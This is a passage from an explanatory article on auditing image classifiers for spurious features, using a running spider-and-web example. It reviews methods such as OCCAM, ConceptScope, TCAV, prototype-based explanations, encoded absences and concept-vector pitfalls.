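| Robust ResNet50 | Standard ImageNet | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Standard ImageNet | 0.803 |
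| VOLO-D5 | Standard ImageNet | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet, then standard | 0.910 |
| BEiT-L/16 | Larger ImageNet, then standard | 0.921 |

The first model was trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input, and the researchers had used it to find the features. Training on the larger version of ImageNet probably helped because that version has separate classes for some of the features, including flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. But American flags still strongly affected the "flagpole" class, as shop fronts did the "bookshop" class.

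Real photographs avoid the traces that editing can leave. But each photograph was selected because it misled at least two of four classifiers, so the collection consists of difficult cases. The scores are useful for comparing models, although models similar to those four may be at a disadvantage. The scores do not measure how often a model would make such mistakes in everyday use.

### Painting a concept out

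Newer methods test what happens when a concept is absent. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, describe one that needs only a classifier's inputs and outputs, so it also works on commercial systems whose internals are secret. It has four steps:

1. A multimodal language model, Gemma 3, looks at the picture and names the concepts in it, without choosing from a fixed list.
2. A segmentation model, SAM 3, marks the area that each concept covers.
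3. An image-editing model, LaMa, paints out one concept at a time and fills the gap with plausible surroundings.
4. The classifier scores the original picture *x* and the edited picture *x*′. The concept's contribution is *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), where *f* is the classifier's confidence in its original answer.

If confidence in "spider" fell from 0.95 to 0.50 when LaMa painted out the web, the web's contribution would be 0.45.

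Russo and colleagues tested the method on 15,380 pictures. Painting out the most influential concept in a picture reduced a ResNet50 classifier's confidence by 94% on average, compared with 84% for concepts found by an earlier method, CE-FAM. A large fall in confidence does not by itself indicate bias, because the concept may be the object being classified. For pictures of macaws, the most influential concepts included "parrot" and "plumage", while "beak" and "eye" had little effect. For "volleyball", they included hair and, for some models, smiling faces. These look more suspicious, but painting out a player's hair or face can also change other parts of the scene.

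The edits could also affect the classifier for reasons unrelated to the concept. Russo and colleagues checked this with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much two sets of pictures differ overall. The distances were very low, 0.76 and 1.20 for the two datasets, so widespread damage is unlikely. But a measure of the whole set could miss a misleading editing artifact in a particular picture. Webs are difficult because their threads cross the spider's legs, so painting them out may erase part of the animal. As a control, an investigator could paint out an equally large area of ordinary background.

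Because OCCAM only removes concepts, it would give the web a low score in the hypothetical classifier that accepts either cue. Choi and Lim combine removal with the opposite test in ConceptScope. For each concept, they hide the area it covers and then, separately, hide everything else. They measure how well each version matches the name of the class, using the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the picture and the name. Two ratios summarise the results, averaged over all pictures of the class:

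- Necessity = match of the full picture ÷ match with the concept hidden
- Sufficiency = match with only the concept visible ÷ match of the full picture

The average of the two is the concept's alignment score. Here is an invented example for one spider photograph, where the full picture has a match of 0.28:

| Concept | Match with concept hidden | Match with only the concept | Necessity | Sufficiency | Alignment |
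|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body and legs | 0.20 | 0.27 | 1.40 | 0.96 | 1.18 |
| Web | 0.26 | 0.24 | 1.08 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

Concepts with unusually high alignment for the class are "target" concepts, and the rest are "context" concepts. With an alignment cut-off of 1.1, the spider's body would be a target concept and the web would be a context concept. ConceptScope then labels a context concept a "bias" if its average activation in the class is more than one standard deviation above the mean for context concepts. A web that appears in most spider pictures would probably count as a bias.

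In this system, "bias" means dataset bias, not model bias. The result also depends on CLIP. If CLIP itself strongly associates webs with spiders, the web could pass the cut-off and count as a target concept, which would hide the bias the investigator is looking for.

### How people judge

Wang and colleagues collected one of the largest sets of human judgements. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they took the five neurons in a network's last hidden layer that contributed most to the class score, giving 5,000 class-feature pairs. An earlier project had already covered 232 of the classes. Paid online workers looked at the five pictures that activated each neuron most, heatmaps of those pictures, and altered versions that exaggerated whatever the neuron detected. They then judged whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background.

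If most of the workers chose one of the last two answers, the feature counted as spurious. This happened for 630 pairs in 357 classes. The researchers then tested 89 models on the ten pictures from each of these classes that showed the spurious features most strongly and the ten that showed them least. Accuracy was 10% to 30% lower on the second group, so the workers' judgements identified features that affect models' accuracy.

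*Spurious Features Everywhere* reports only 322 spurious features in 230 classes of the same dataset. One reason is that the researchers used a stricter standard, looking for features that could trigger a class by themselves. They also used a different model and examined ten components per class instead of five neurons, so the stricter standard does not explain the whole difference.

Some of the workers' votes were close, such as the 3 to 2 vote that one feature for the Alpine ibex, a wild goat, was spurious. The majority thought the heatmaps highlighted the mountain or background, while the other two thought they highlighted the animal, and one mentioned its head and leg. The workers disagreed about what the neuron detected, not about whether a mountain is part of an ibex, so a clearer heatmap might have settled the matter. With a spider's web, people would more likely agree on what was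 highlighted but disagree about whether a model should use it. The form gave workers no way to express that second kind of doubt, because a web would count as a "separate object".

Workers judged whether each feature was core or spurious for a particular class. For example, one neuron that responded to flowers was core for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly". Of the spurious features, 63.8% were core for some other class.

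This overlap can reverse the usual pattern, so that models do worse when the spurious feature is present. For "car wheel", average accuracy was 54.2% lower on pictures that prominently showed the body of the car, which is a core feature of several car classes. This is partly a labeling problem. In the five classes with the strongest reversals, 80% of the pictures with the most prominent spurious features contained objects from more than one ImageNet class, compared with 8% of the pictures where those features were least prominent. Similarly, a picture of a garden spider in its web could be correctly labeled as either the spider or the web. If the dataset labels it as the spider, the answer "spider web" counts as an error even though it may describe the picture correctly.

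### Testing a written rule

Enouen and Galhotra gave GPT-3.5 two conditions for calling a concept spurious: the concept is not an attribute of the object itself, and its link with the label may come from dataset bias instead of a causal connection. The prompt does not state whether a concept must meet both. Applying the wording by hand to three cases shows why the ambiguity matters.

| Task | Concept | Not an attribute of the object? | Linked only through dataset bias? |
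|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds or land birds | Beach | Yes | Probably |
| Spiders or beetles | Web | Yes | Doubtful, because spiders build webs |
| Blond or dark hair | Female face | No, if the object is the person | Probably |

The beach meets both conditions, although the second is debatable because many water birds live near beaches. The web is spurious if one condition is enough, but perhaps legitimate if both must hold. The hair example is more worrying because gender is the known bias in that dataset and "female-face" is on the researchers' list of possible concepts. If both conditions must hold, the rule would classify "female-face" as legitimate, since a face is a physical attribute of a person. Defining the object as the hair instead of the person would fix this case.

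The six students in the same study also received different instructions for image patches and words. They had to mark patch concepts that did not focus on the correct object, and word concepts that seemed "irrelevant or non-causal for the prediction". The instruction for words requires a harder judgement, which may help explain why the students agreed much less about words than about patches.

Enouen and Galhotra acknowledge another limitation of their method, that it labels each concept only once for the whole task. This works reasonably well when a model only separates water birds from land birds. In a classifier with ImageNet's classes, marking "web" as spurious might improve the recognition of wolf spiders, but it would also remove the main evidence for "spider web". The question put to a student, an expert or a language model should therefore name the class and the place of use, as in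 "Should this model use a web to recognise wolf spiders in people's homes?"

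## What an inactive expected concept means

An investigator may also find that a concept the classifier should use has no apparent effect. Suppose "eight legs" has no measured effect on the class "spider". The training photographs may rarely show legs, which would be a reason to collect more that do. But at least five other causes can produce the same result, and each needs a different check.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
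|---|---|---|
| The training pictures rarely show the legs | Look at a sample of the pictures as the network receives them | Few pictures with countable legs, or many wrong labels |
| A shortcut made the legs unnecessary | Retrain on pictures in which webs don't predict the label | The legs begin to affect the score |
| The network detects the legs but doesn't use them | Train a linear classifier to find legs in the activations, then measure relevance | Accurate detection but no relevance |
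| The information about legs is spread over many neurons | Test a direction in the layer as well as single neurons | The direction detects legs, but no single neuron does |
| The legs are hidden in this one picture | Compare the picture with others of its class | Legs matter in most of the others |
| The method failed to find the concept | Paint out the legs, with a control edit elsewhere | The score falls although the method found nothing |

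Only the first two causes point to the dataset. More than one can apply at once.

### Pictures that don't show the legs

Wrong labels are common in some animal classes. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) had 20 experts check the 13,450 ImageNet test pictures of wild animals, which cover 269 classes. They found that 12.3% had the wrong label and another 2.2% were too blurry to identify the animal. Some pictures showed stuffed toys or other artificial animals.

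Labels for insects and their relatives had many errors, probably because few people know these animals well. In the "centipede" class, 60% of the pictures were wrong, and most of these showed millipedes or furry caterpillars. Centipedes have one pair of legs per body segment and millipedes mostly have two, so "one pair per segment" is a good guide to the animal but would be a poor guide to the label in such data. In the "black-footed ferret" class, only 2 of 50 pictures were correct, and almost all the others showed domestic ferrets in people's houses.

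Luccioni and Rolnick attribute the errors mainly to inexperience. The people who labelled the pictures had no special training, and the image search that supplied the pictures relied on the photographers' own descriptions. The experts did not check the training pictures, which probably contain similar errors.

Even when a photograph is correct and sharp, preprocessing can remove the legs before the image reaches the network. For their ImageNet experiments with SemanticLens, Dreyer and colleagues used a common procedure that shrinks each picture to 256 × 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 × 224. The crop removes 23% of the picture's area, which may include the ends of the legs. Shrinking also removes detail. A leg that is 30 pixels thick in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide becomes less than two pixels thick.

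The investigator should therefore look at the pictures after these steps. If they can make out the legs in 30 of 200 randomly chosen spider pictures, or 15%, the share in the whole collection is probably between 10% and 20%. Such a low share makes missing legs a plausible cause but doesn't prove it, because a network can learn from features that appear in only a minority of pictures.

### A shortcut that made the legs unnecessary

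The legs may be visible in nearly every picture and still have no effect on the prediction, because the web was easier to learn. According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), networks sometimes rely on one feature even when another predicts the label equally well or better.

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the legitimate feature. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that networks that appeared to depend heavily on spurious features had often learned the core features well too, in some cases even when no training example broke the spurious correlation. The reliance on spurious features came largely from the last layer, which gave them too much weight.

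This suggests a check. The investigator freezes every layer except the last and retrains the last layer on a small set of pictures without the spurious link. For the spider classifier, the set could contain 100 pictures each of spiders with webs, spiders without webs, beetles with webs and beetles without webs. Suppose the last layer originally computed the "spider" score as

0.2 × legs + 1.5 × web

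and retraining changed it to

1.4 × legs + 0.1 × web

The frozen layers must have detected the legs all along, since retraining changed only how much the last layer used them. Before retraining, the legs were unnecessary because the model could classify the images by the web alone.

The strength of the shortcut also matters. In experiments in *Complexity Matters* (2024), networks gradually relied less on a weak spurious link as they learned the core feature, but their reliance on a strong link remained high even after long training. Retraining the last layer helped both early and late in training, but more so early on.

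The check can also fail. *Freeze then Train* (2022) shows that ordinary training learns the core features well only if they are much less noisy than the spurious ones. A feature's noise is roughly how often the label differs from what the feature suggests. If the core features are noisier, training can leave the network with worse features than it had after pretraining on other data.

In the invented spider collection, the web rule is wrong for 6% of the pictures. If hidden and folded legs made a leg rule wrong for 15%, legs would be a less reliable cue than webs. The network might then never learn to detect legs properly, and retraining the last layer could not fix that. The first two causes would be hard to separate, because the poor visibility of the legs would have made the network more likely to learn the web shortcut.

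### Legs that the network detects but doesn't use

A network may also encode the legs without using them. In a TCAV test, the linear classifier would then find the legs in new pictures, but the directional derivatives would be close to zero.

There may be a good reason for a network not to use the legs. Leg count separates spiders from beetles, but it does not separate the ImageNet classes garden spider, wolf spider and harvestman, which all have eight legs. Whether "eight legs" should be an expected concept for a spider therefore depends on the other classes too. Another body part may also be enough. If all the spiders in a collection have a round abdomen and none of the beetles do, the network can recognise the spiders by the abdomen alone.

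A search through single neurons may miss a concept that the network represents across many neurons. Suppose the direction for "eight legs" has length 1 and involves 100 neurons equally. Each neuron's entry is then 0.1, because 100 × 0.1² = 1. If the concept strengthens by 2 units along this direction, each neuron's activation rises by only 2 × 0.1 = 0.2.

Suppose each neuron also varies randomly from picture to picture, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The change in any one neuron is hard to notice because it is less than half of this random variation. The direction combines all 100 neurons. If their random variations are independent, the standard deviation along the direction is still 0.5, but the change is 2, four times as large. A linear classifier would find the concept easily, but a search for a "leg neuron" would probably fail.

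### When no description fits

Some concepts go unnoticed because nobody has a label for them. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) presents a method that describes a neuron with combinations of labels, such as "water or river, but not blue". The method starts with single labels and builds longer combinations step by step, keeping those that best match the parts of the pictures where the neuron is active.

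"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" describes 512 neurons in a scene-recognition network using combinations of 1,105 labelled concepts. The best single label for one neuron was "bullring", but a longer description showed that it responded to sports fields in general. Another neuron's description was "cradle or bus or fire escape". These all have vertical rails, a concept missing from the vocabulary, so a search for a neuron labelled "vertical rails" would have found none.

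On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between a neuron's activity and its description rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, which still left much of the activity unexplained. Mu and Andreas warn against treating a missing explanation as proof that a model does not encode a concept or a bias.

Their warning applies to the ox audit, in which no neuron matched the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that more training data could improve the model in such areas. This may be right, but the way they labelled the neurons leaves other explanations open:

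- **Relevance:** They first removed neurons with little relevance to "ox". A neuron that responded to Herefords but did not affect the "ox" score would have disappeared at this stage.
- **Competition between labels:** Each remaining neuron received only its best-matching label. Herefords are reddish brown with a white face, so a neuron that responded to them might have ended up under "brown" or "face", which were also on the list.
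- **Ambiguous names:** The text descriptions used the bare names, as in "an image of Hereford". Hereford is also an English city, and Angus is a Scottish county and a man's name, so the descriptions may have matched pictures of the cattle poorly.
- **Several neurons:** The network may represent each breed through a combination of neurons for colour, face and body shape.

One could easily investigate further by counting the Angus and Hereford cattle in the training pictures, testing whether the model recognises new pictures of them as oxen, and training a linear classifier to find each breed in the activations. If the breeds were rare in the training data and the model often missed them, adding more pictures of them would be a sensible remedy. If the model recognised them without a dedicated neuron, little would need fixing. The two breeds are also debatable as expected concepts for this class,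 because people mostly raise them for beef, while an ox is usually a working animal.

### Comparing one picture with the rest of its class

Sometimes the legs matter in most pictures of spiders but not in the one under study, where a leaf may hide them. To recognise such a case, an investigator needs to know which concepts usually matter for the class.

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for this called prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX). For each training picture of a class, PCX first computes the relevance of every concept to the class score. It scales these relevances so that their absolute values add up to 1 for each picture. The experiments treat each neuron as a concept, although the method also works with directions.

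PCX then describes the whole class with a Gaussian mixture model, a sum of several bell-shaped distributions:

*p*(*ν*) = *λ*₁ *N*(*ν*; *μ*₁, *Σ*₁) + *λ*₂ *N*(*ν*; *μ*₂, *Σ*₂) + …

Here *ν* is the list of relevances for a picture. Each distribution *N* has a mean *μ* and a covariance matrix *Σ*, which describes how the relevances vary together. The weights *λ* add up to 1. Each mean is a prototype, representing one typical way the network recognises the class. PCX shows the training picture closest to each prototype to make the prototype easier to understand.

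For a new picture, the logarithm of *p*(*ν*) measures how ordinary the network's use of concepts is. The difference from a prototype, Δ = *ν* − *μ*, shows which concepts the network used more or less than usual. Here is an invented example for one spider photograph:

| Concept | Prototype | This picture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Body | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Web | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.6 |

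The network normally relies on legs for half of its decision, but here it relied mostly on the web. The investigator should look at the photograph first. If the legs are out of sight, that explains their low relevance, and there is no need to look for a cause in the class as a whole. If they are clearly visible, the web may have contributed more than usual. Because the relevances are shares, this would lower the legs' share even if the legs contributed as much as before. Checking the unscaled values can show whether this happened.

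Whether −0.4 is a large difference depends on how much the legs' relevance varies within the class, which the covariance matrix shows. This picture is very unusual if the relevance usually stays within 0.05 of the prototype, but not if it often varies by 0.3.

A class can have several prototypes. For "bald eagle", one of the networks had separate prototypes for birds flying over water and birds sitting on branches. A spider class might have one prototype for close-ups and another, with relevances of (0.15, 0.10, 0.75), for small spiders in large webs. The photograph in the table differs from the second prototype by only (−0.05, 0, +0.05), so it would be quite ordinary.

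The method works better with relevances than with activations. In one test, Dreyer and colleagues tried to match new pictures to the right class within groups of eight related ImageNet classes, such as cats or snakes. Depending on the network, relevances gave average scores of 56% to 71%, compared with 25% to 42% for average activations.

### What prototypes showed about ImageNet

Prototypes can also reveal why an expected concept is weak, because a group of faulty pictures may produce a prototype of its own. Dreyer and colleagues found these problems in ImageNet's training pictures:

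| Class | Problem |
|---|---|
| Lacewing, an insect with transparent wings | Includes leopard lacewings, which are butterflies |
| Tiger cat | Includes tigers |
| Passenger car, meaning a railway carriage | Includes cars and buses |
| Milk can, Windsor tie, red-breasted merganser | Many blurred, low-resolution pictures |
| Pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet | Includes soldiers whose heads are outside the picture |

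The wrong labels probably come from ambiguous names, since ImageNet's creators collected pictures by searching for keywords. Someone who noticed that "transparent wings" had little relevance to some lacewing pictures could discover that those pictures show butterflies.

The networks learned from the blurred pictures to treat blur as evidence. One network labelled a blurred picture from an unrelated collection "Windsor tie", and PCX did not flag the picture as unusual because blur was also an important concept in that class's prototype.

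In the helmet pictures, cropping removed the helmet, so the network learned to use the uniform and the face. The cropping may have come from data augmentation, in which developers train a network on altered copies of pictures, including random crops. Random cropping could also remove a spider's legs from a picture and leave its web.

PCX compares each picture with what is usual for its class, so a biased class will have a biased prototype. In one network's prototype for "carton", the most characteristic concept was a Chinese watermark that appears on many of the training pictures. A watermarked carton would therefore look normal, and one without the watermark might look unusual.

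A heavily biased spider classifier might have the prototype (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) for legs, body and web. The photograph from the earlier example would match it exactly. A spider on a kitchen wall, with relevances of (0.6, 0.4, 0), would differ by (+0.5, +0.3, −0.8), and PCX would show the legs as overused and the web as underused, so someone has to judge the prototype itself before using it as a standard.

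The results also depend on the number of prototypes, which the investigator chooses. The "carton" class contains a group of pictures of cats in boxes, which received its own prototype only when the number was high enough. With few pictures, the covariance estimates become unstable.

### Absence as evidence

Even if "eight legs" has no relevance to the "spider" score, it can affect the decision by lowering the "beetle" score. The absence of eight legs would then count as evidence for a beetle.

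Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept in a given picture if adding the concept lowers the neuron's activation:

*f*(picture with the concept) < *f*(picture without the concept)

To become active when a concept is missing, a neuron needs a negative weight on its connection from a neuron that detects the concept, and a source of positive input. The positive input can come from another concept, an average over the previous layer or a constant. Without it, a neuron that turns negative sums into zero would output zero whether or not the concept was there.

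The web can work in the same way. Suppose the spider classifier calculates its two scores as follows:

- Spider: 2 × legs
- Beetle: 3 − 2 × web

The constant 3 is the positive source. The classifier converts the difference between the scores into a probability.

| Picture | Legs | Web | "Spider" score | "Beetle" score | Probability of "spider" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider in a web | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
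| Spider on a wall | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 27% |

The "spider" score depends only on the legs, so an audit of that class would find the expected concept and no bias, even though the web determines the model's answer.

Explaining the "beetle" score for ordinary beetle pictures would not reveal the problem either. There is no web in these pictures, so multiplying its activation by the gradient of the score gives a relevance of 0 × (−2) = 0. Hesse and colleagues propose two changes to standard methods:

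- **Non-target attribution** explains a class's score on pictures from other classes. For the "beetle" score on a picture of a spider in a web, the web's relevance is 1 × (−2) = −2. The negative value suggests that the model treats the absence of a web as evidence for a beetle.
- **Visualisation by minimisation** looks for pictures or patches that reduce a neuron's value as much as possible, whereas standard visualisation looks for those that increase it. For the "beetle" output, these would include webs. The search has to use the value before the neuron turns negative sums into zero, because otherwise all suppressed values would look the same.

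Attributions can be noisy, so a negative value doesn't prove that the concept lowers the class score. The investigator can test this by adding the concept to a picture and checking whether the class score falls. TCAV could also detect the effect in this example if someone tested "web" for the class "beetle". Every directional derivative would be negative, so the TCAV score would be 0.

### Encoded absences in ImageNet models

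To see whether real networks use absences, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 pictures that most activated each channel, or filter, in the last layer before the classification stage, and pasted a small patch into a corner of each picture. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with one of the patches that activated the channel least. These least-activating patches suppressed nearly all channels in VGG19 and ResNet-50 significantly more than random patches did, and they had the same effect on 615 of the 768 neurons in a vision transformer.

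These counts show that suppression is widespread, but not that every case matters. The definition includes any decrease, however small, and the researchers searched for the patches most likely to cause one.

Suppression had a more modest effect on the networks' answers. When the researchers pasted eight patches into each correctly classified picture, ResNet-50 changed its answer in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches, but the patches also added evidence for other classes. When the researchers allowed the patches only to suppress neurons, the answer changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches. They chose the patches using only the most important channel for each picture, so the full effect of suppression may be larger.

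In the examples examined, features of one class often suppressed a channel that helped to recognise a similar class. For instance, one channel that was important for border collies was suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. Ruling out similar animals is sensible, so an encoded absence is not necessarily a bias.

Mu and Andreas describe neurons with "but not" phrases, such as "water but not blue." Patches that showed the excluded concept reduced activation hardly more than random patches did, so this phrase describes where a neuron is active and doesn't imply that blue suppresses it.

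### A skin-lesion experiment

Encoded absences matter for bias because a network can use both the presence and the absence of a concept as a shortcut, and a correction may remove only one of the two. Hesse and colleagues tested this with photographs of skin lesions. In a widely used collection, coloured patches often appear next to benign lesions, and a network can learn to use them to classify the lesion. The researchers recreated this bias by adding an artificial patch to every benign training picture and to none of the malignant ones.

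They trained one network without any correction and two with a penalty. The first penalty, "presence debiasing", discouraged the network from using the patch as evidence for "benign". The second, "presence and absence debiasing", also discouraged it from using the patch as evidence against "malignant". In simplified form, the second network minimised

classification error + *λ* × (patch relevance to "benign" + patch relevance to "malignant")

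where both relevances are absolute values and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Presence debiasing uses only the first relevance, with double weight to keep the comparison fair. A fourth network learned from pictures without patches.

The researchers then tested the networks on pictures with the same bias as in training, pictures without patches, and pictures with the bias inverted, so that only malignant lesions had patches. The table shows average accuracy over five training runs.

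| Network | Same bias | No patches | Inverted bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Presence debiasing | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Presence and absence debiasing | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Trained without the bias | – | 0.81 | – |

The uncorrected network had learned little except the patch. Without patches, it was right about half the time, because it called nearly every lesion malignant. With the bias inverted, it was almost always wrong.

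Presence debiasing looked successful on pictures without patches, where accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.77. But in the inverted test, the network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch and only 17% of those with one. It had largely stopped using the patch as evidence for "benign" but still relied on the patch's absence to predict "malignant".

This can happen because the answer depends on the difference between two scores. In the spider example, the difference is

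spider − beetle = 2 × legs + 2 × web − 3

A second classifier with the scores "spider" = 2 × legs + 2 × web and "beetle" = 3 has the same difference between its scores as the first, so it gives the same answer for every picture. A penalty on the web's relevance to "spider" would affect the second classifier but not the first. Training could therefore avoid the penalty by moving the web's influence from the "spider" score to the "beetle" score.

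Penalising both outputs raised accuracy on pictures without patches to 0.81, the same as for the network trained without the bias. Hesse and colleagues conclude that their strategy removed the bias. The inverted test suggests that part of it remained, because the penalised network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43% of those with one. If it had ignored the patches completely, the two figures would have been about the same.

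The inverted test was even more important in a second experiment, where the bias was weaker and present in only half of the training pictures. On pictures without patches, the three networks were almost equally accurate, at 0.82, 0.83 and 0.83, but with the bias inverted, their accuracy was 0.41, 0.46 and 0.64. A developer who tested only on clean pictures would have seen no reason to prefer the third network. A vision transformer trained on the original, stronger bias gave similar results, although penalising both outputs had a smaller advantage over presence debiasing, with accuracies of 0.60 and 0.56 on the inverted pictures.

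The method roughly doubled the computation in this experiment, and it needs more as the number of classes grows. It also requires an outline of the unwanted concept in each training picture, which is easy for an artificial patch but harder for a web. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty by testing on unbiased pictures, which a developer may not have.

### A spider without a web

When a classifier labels a spider on a kitchen wall "beetle", the missing web could be responsible in two ways. The "spider" score may be low because it lacks the support a web normally provides, or the "beetle" score may be high because there is no web to suppress it. An explanation of the "spider" score alone would show only the first.

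To tell them apart, the investigator can add a web to the photograph without covering the animal and record the "spider" and "beetle" scores. If "spider" rises, the classifier uses the web's presence as evidence for a spider. If "beetle" falls, it uses the web's absence as evidence for a beetle. Both can happen at once. Adding a similar pattern of lines, such as a wire fence, helps check that the web changed the scores and not the editing itself.

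The same test works for the legs. If painting them out leaves the "spider" score unchanged but raises the "beetle" score, the classifier was already using the legs, so there is no need to collect more photographs of them to teach it to do so.

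## When the explanation itself is wrong

The checks so far assume that a vector, neuron or unit called "web" really responds to webs. If it responds to something else, an investigator may report a bias that the classifier doesn't have, or miss one that it does.

### A "web" vector that responds to leaves

The linear classifier behind a CAV, also called a probe, can use any difference between the concept pictures and the comparison pictures. If most of the spiderweb pictures were taken in gardens and most of the comparison pictures were not, leaves will separate the two groups almost as well as webs do.

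Suppose one direction in a layer stands for webs and another, at right angles to it, stands for leaves. The garden pictures might then produce the vector 0.6 × web + 0.8 × leaves, which the investigator would label "web". The table shows how this vector would mislead the investigator about two invented classifiers.

| What affects the "spider" score | Product with a correct web vector | Product with the faulty vector | Outcome |
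|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves raise it by 1 | 0 | 0.8 | False alarm |
| Webs raise it by 1, leaves lower it by 1 | 1 | −0.2 | Missed bias |

Repeating the test with new random pictures would probably not expose the fault. The repeats guard against vectors that arise by chance, but the web pictures show the same leaves every time, so the false result would still be statistically significant.

*Probing the Probes* measured how well a probe can do without the concept it is named after:

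1. Train an ordinary probe for a concept such as "horse" on 50 pictures with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run the probe on more pictures without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as "horse".
3. Train a second, deliberately misaligned probe to separate these 50 mistakes from other pictures without horses.
4. Test both probes on the same 100 pictures with a horse and 100 without.

Across 148 concepts in a ResNet50 network, ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy, and misaligned probes, which were trained without the concept, averaged 74%. Guessing would give 50%, so the misaligned probes achieved about three quarters of the ordinary probes' gain over guessing. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents its concept.

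The two vectors for each concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. By comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Some of that 0.62 comes from the procedure, because the second probe was trained on the pictures the first probe got wrong.

When the researchers generated images to match the ordinary "car" vector, the images contained road and vegetation. They then removed the part that the ordinary vector *v* shared with the misaligned vector *m*, both of length 1:

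*v*(cleaned) = *v* − (*v* · *m*) *m*

Road and vegetation became much less prominent. In the garden example, if *m* pointed only towards leaves, the calculation would be (0.6, 0.8) − 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0), so only the web would remain. But a web probe might also mistake fishing nets and lace for webs, and subtracting those mistakes could remove part of what distinguishes a web. The paper suggests this correction for future research.

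### Pattern-based vectors

An ordinary CAV can point the wrong way even if the concept pictures share no background. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, trace this to how the linear classifier is trained. It is optimized to separate two groups as well as possible, so it also uses neurons unrelated to the concept if they help cancel out noise.

In this invented example, the first neuron responds to webs and bright light, and the second only to bright light.

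| Picture | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| No web, dim | 0 | 0 |
| No web, bright | 3 | 3 |
| Web, dim | 1 | 0 |
| Web, bright | 4 | 3 |

A web adds 1 to the first neuron and nothing to the second, so the true direction of "web" is (1, 0). But subtracting the second neuron from the first separates the groups best, because the result is 1 with a web and 0 without, regardless of the light. The classifier's direction is therefore (0.71, −0.71).

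This difference can hide a bias. If the "spider" score is the sum of the two neurons, its gradient is (1, 1), and the dot product of that gradient with the classifier's direction is 0, even though a web raises the score by 1. The difference can also cause a false alarm. If the score is the negative of the second neuron, it depends only on the light, but the dot product is 0.71.

Pahde and colleagues recommend a pattern-based CAV, which predicts each neuron's activation from the concept label rather than the label from the activations. With yes-or-no labels, this gives the same direction as the earlier shortcut, the difference between the two groups' average activations. In this example, the difference is (2.5, 1.5) − (1.5, 1.5) = (1, 0), which is the correct direction.

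Researchers tested pattern-based concept vectors on concepts whose true direction they could measure. They added timestamps to pictures of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands and changed body parts on computer-generated birds, then compared the activations with and without each change. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, the pattern-based vectors were closer to the true direction than ordinary concept vectors were.

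The birds also provided a test of TCAV. Each class had one defining body part and the other parts were random, so the networks had to use the defining part. Its TCAV score should therefore have been far from 0.5. With pattern-based vectors, the average distance from 0.5 was the largest possible in all three networks tested, compared with only one network for ordinary vectors.

Ordinary vectors are still better for detecting whether a concept is present in a picture, and pattern-based vectors don't solve the problem of the leaves. If both web pictures in the table had been bright and both others dim, the difference of the averages would have been (4, 3), which mostly represents light.

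*Probing the Probes* replaced the backgrounds of pictures with random images, then compared several kinds of vector on those pictures. Some probes learned from outlines of the concept, so they had to match the area it covered.

| Vector | Accuracy, original pictures | Accuracy, random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Pattern-based | 80.4% | 53.5% |
| Trained on outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% |
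| Trained on outlines, same weights at every position | 72.8% | 60.7% |

Pattern-based vectors did slightly worse than ordinary ones on random backgrounds, and more training pictures did not help them. If 99 of 100 web pictures show leaves, the one without leaves hardly changes the average. Even the best vectors were only about 11 percentage points better than guessing, although pasting onto random backgrounds may have made the pictures harder to classify.

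### Backgrounds in the concept pictures

In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) studied which backgrounds affect concept vectors. They trained vectors to mark the area a concept covers in a picture, using more than 50 concepts and seven networks. They then cut the objects out of test pictures, pasted them onto ten kinds of scene and measured the overlap between the marked area and the object. The table shows how much the overlap on three kinds of scene differed from that on arbitrary scenes.

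| Concept | Forest | Indoors | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladybug | +18.4% | −19.4% | −9.5% |
| Cat | −1.7% | +8.4% | +2.1% |
| Street sign | +6.6% | −12.9% | −9.7% |

The gain for ladybugs in forests was the largest among the 50 ImageNet concepts. This suggests that the "ladybug" vector responds to vegetation, but a red insect may also be easier to pick out against green leaves.

Most concept vectors did worse indoors, and nearly all did worse among machinery, probably because these scenes contain so much detail. The cat vectors' improvement indoors is therefore more informative. Street signs were harder to find on roads, where they usually appear, so a poor result on one background does not show what the vector learned.

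To find out whether a bias comes from the concept pictures or from the network, Schwalbe and colleagues also trained vectors on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. If the bias disappears, it came from the concept pictures. If it remains, the network may represent the concept differently in different settings, which would be worth reporting, or the scene may just be difficult.

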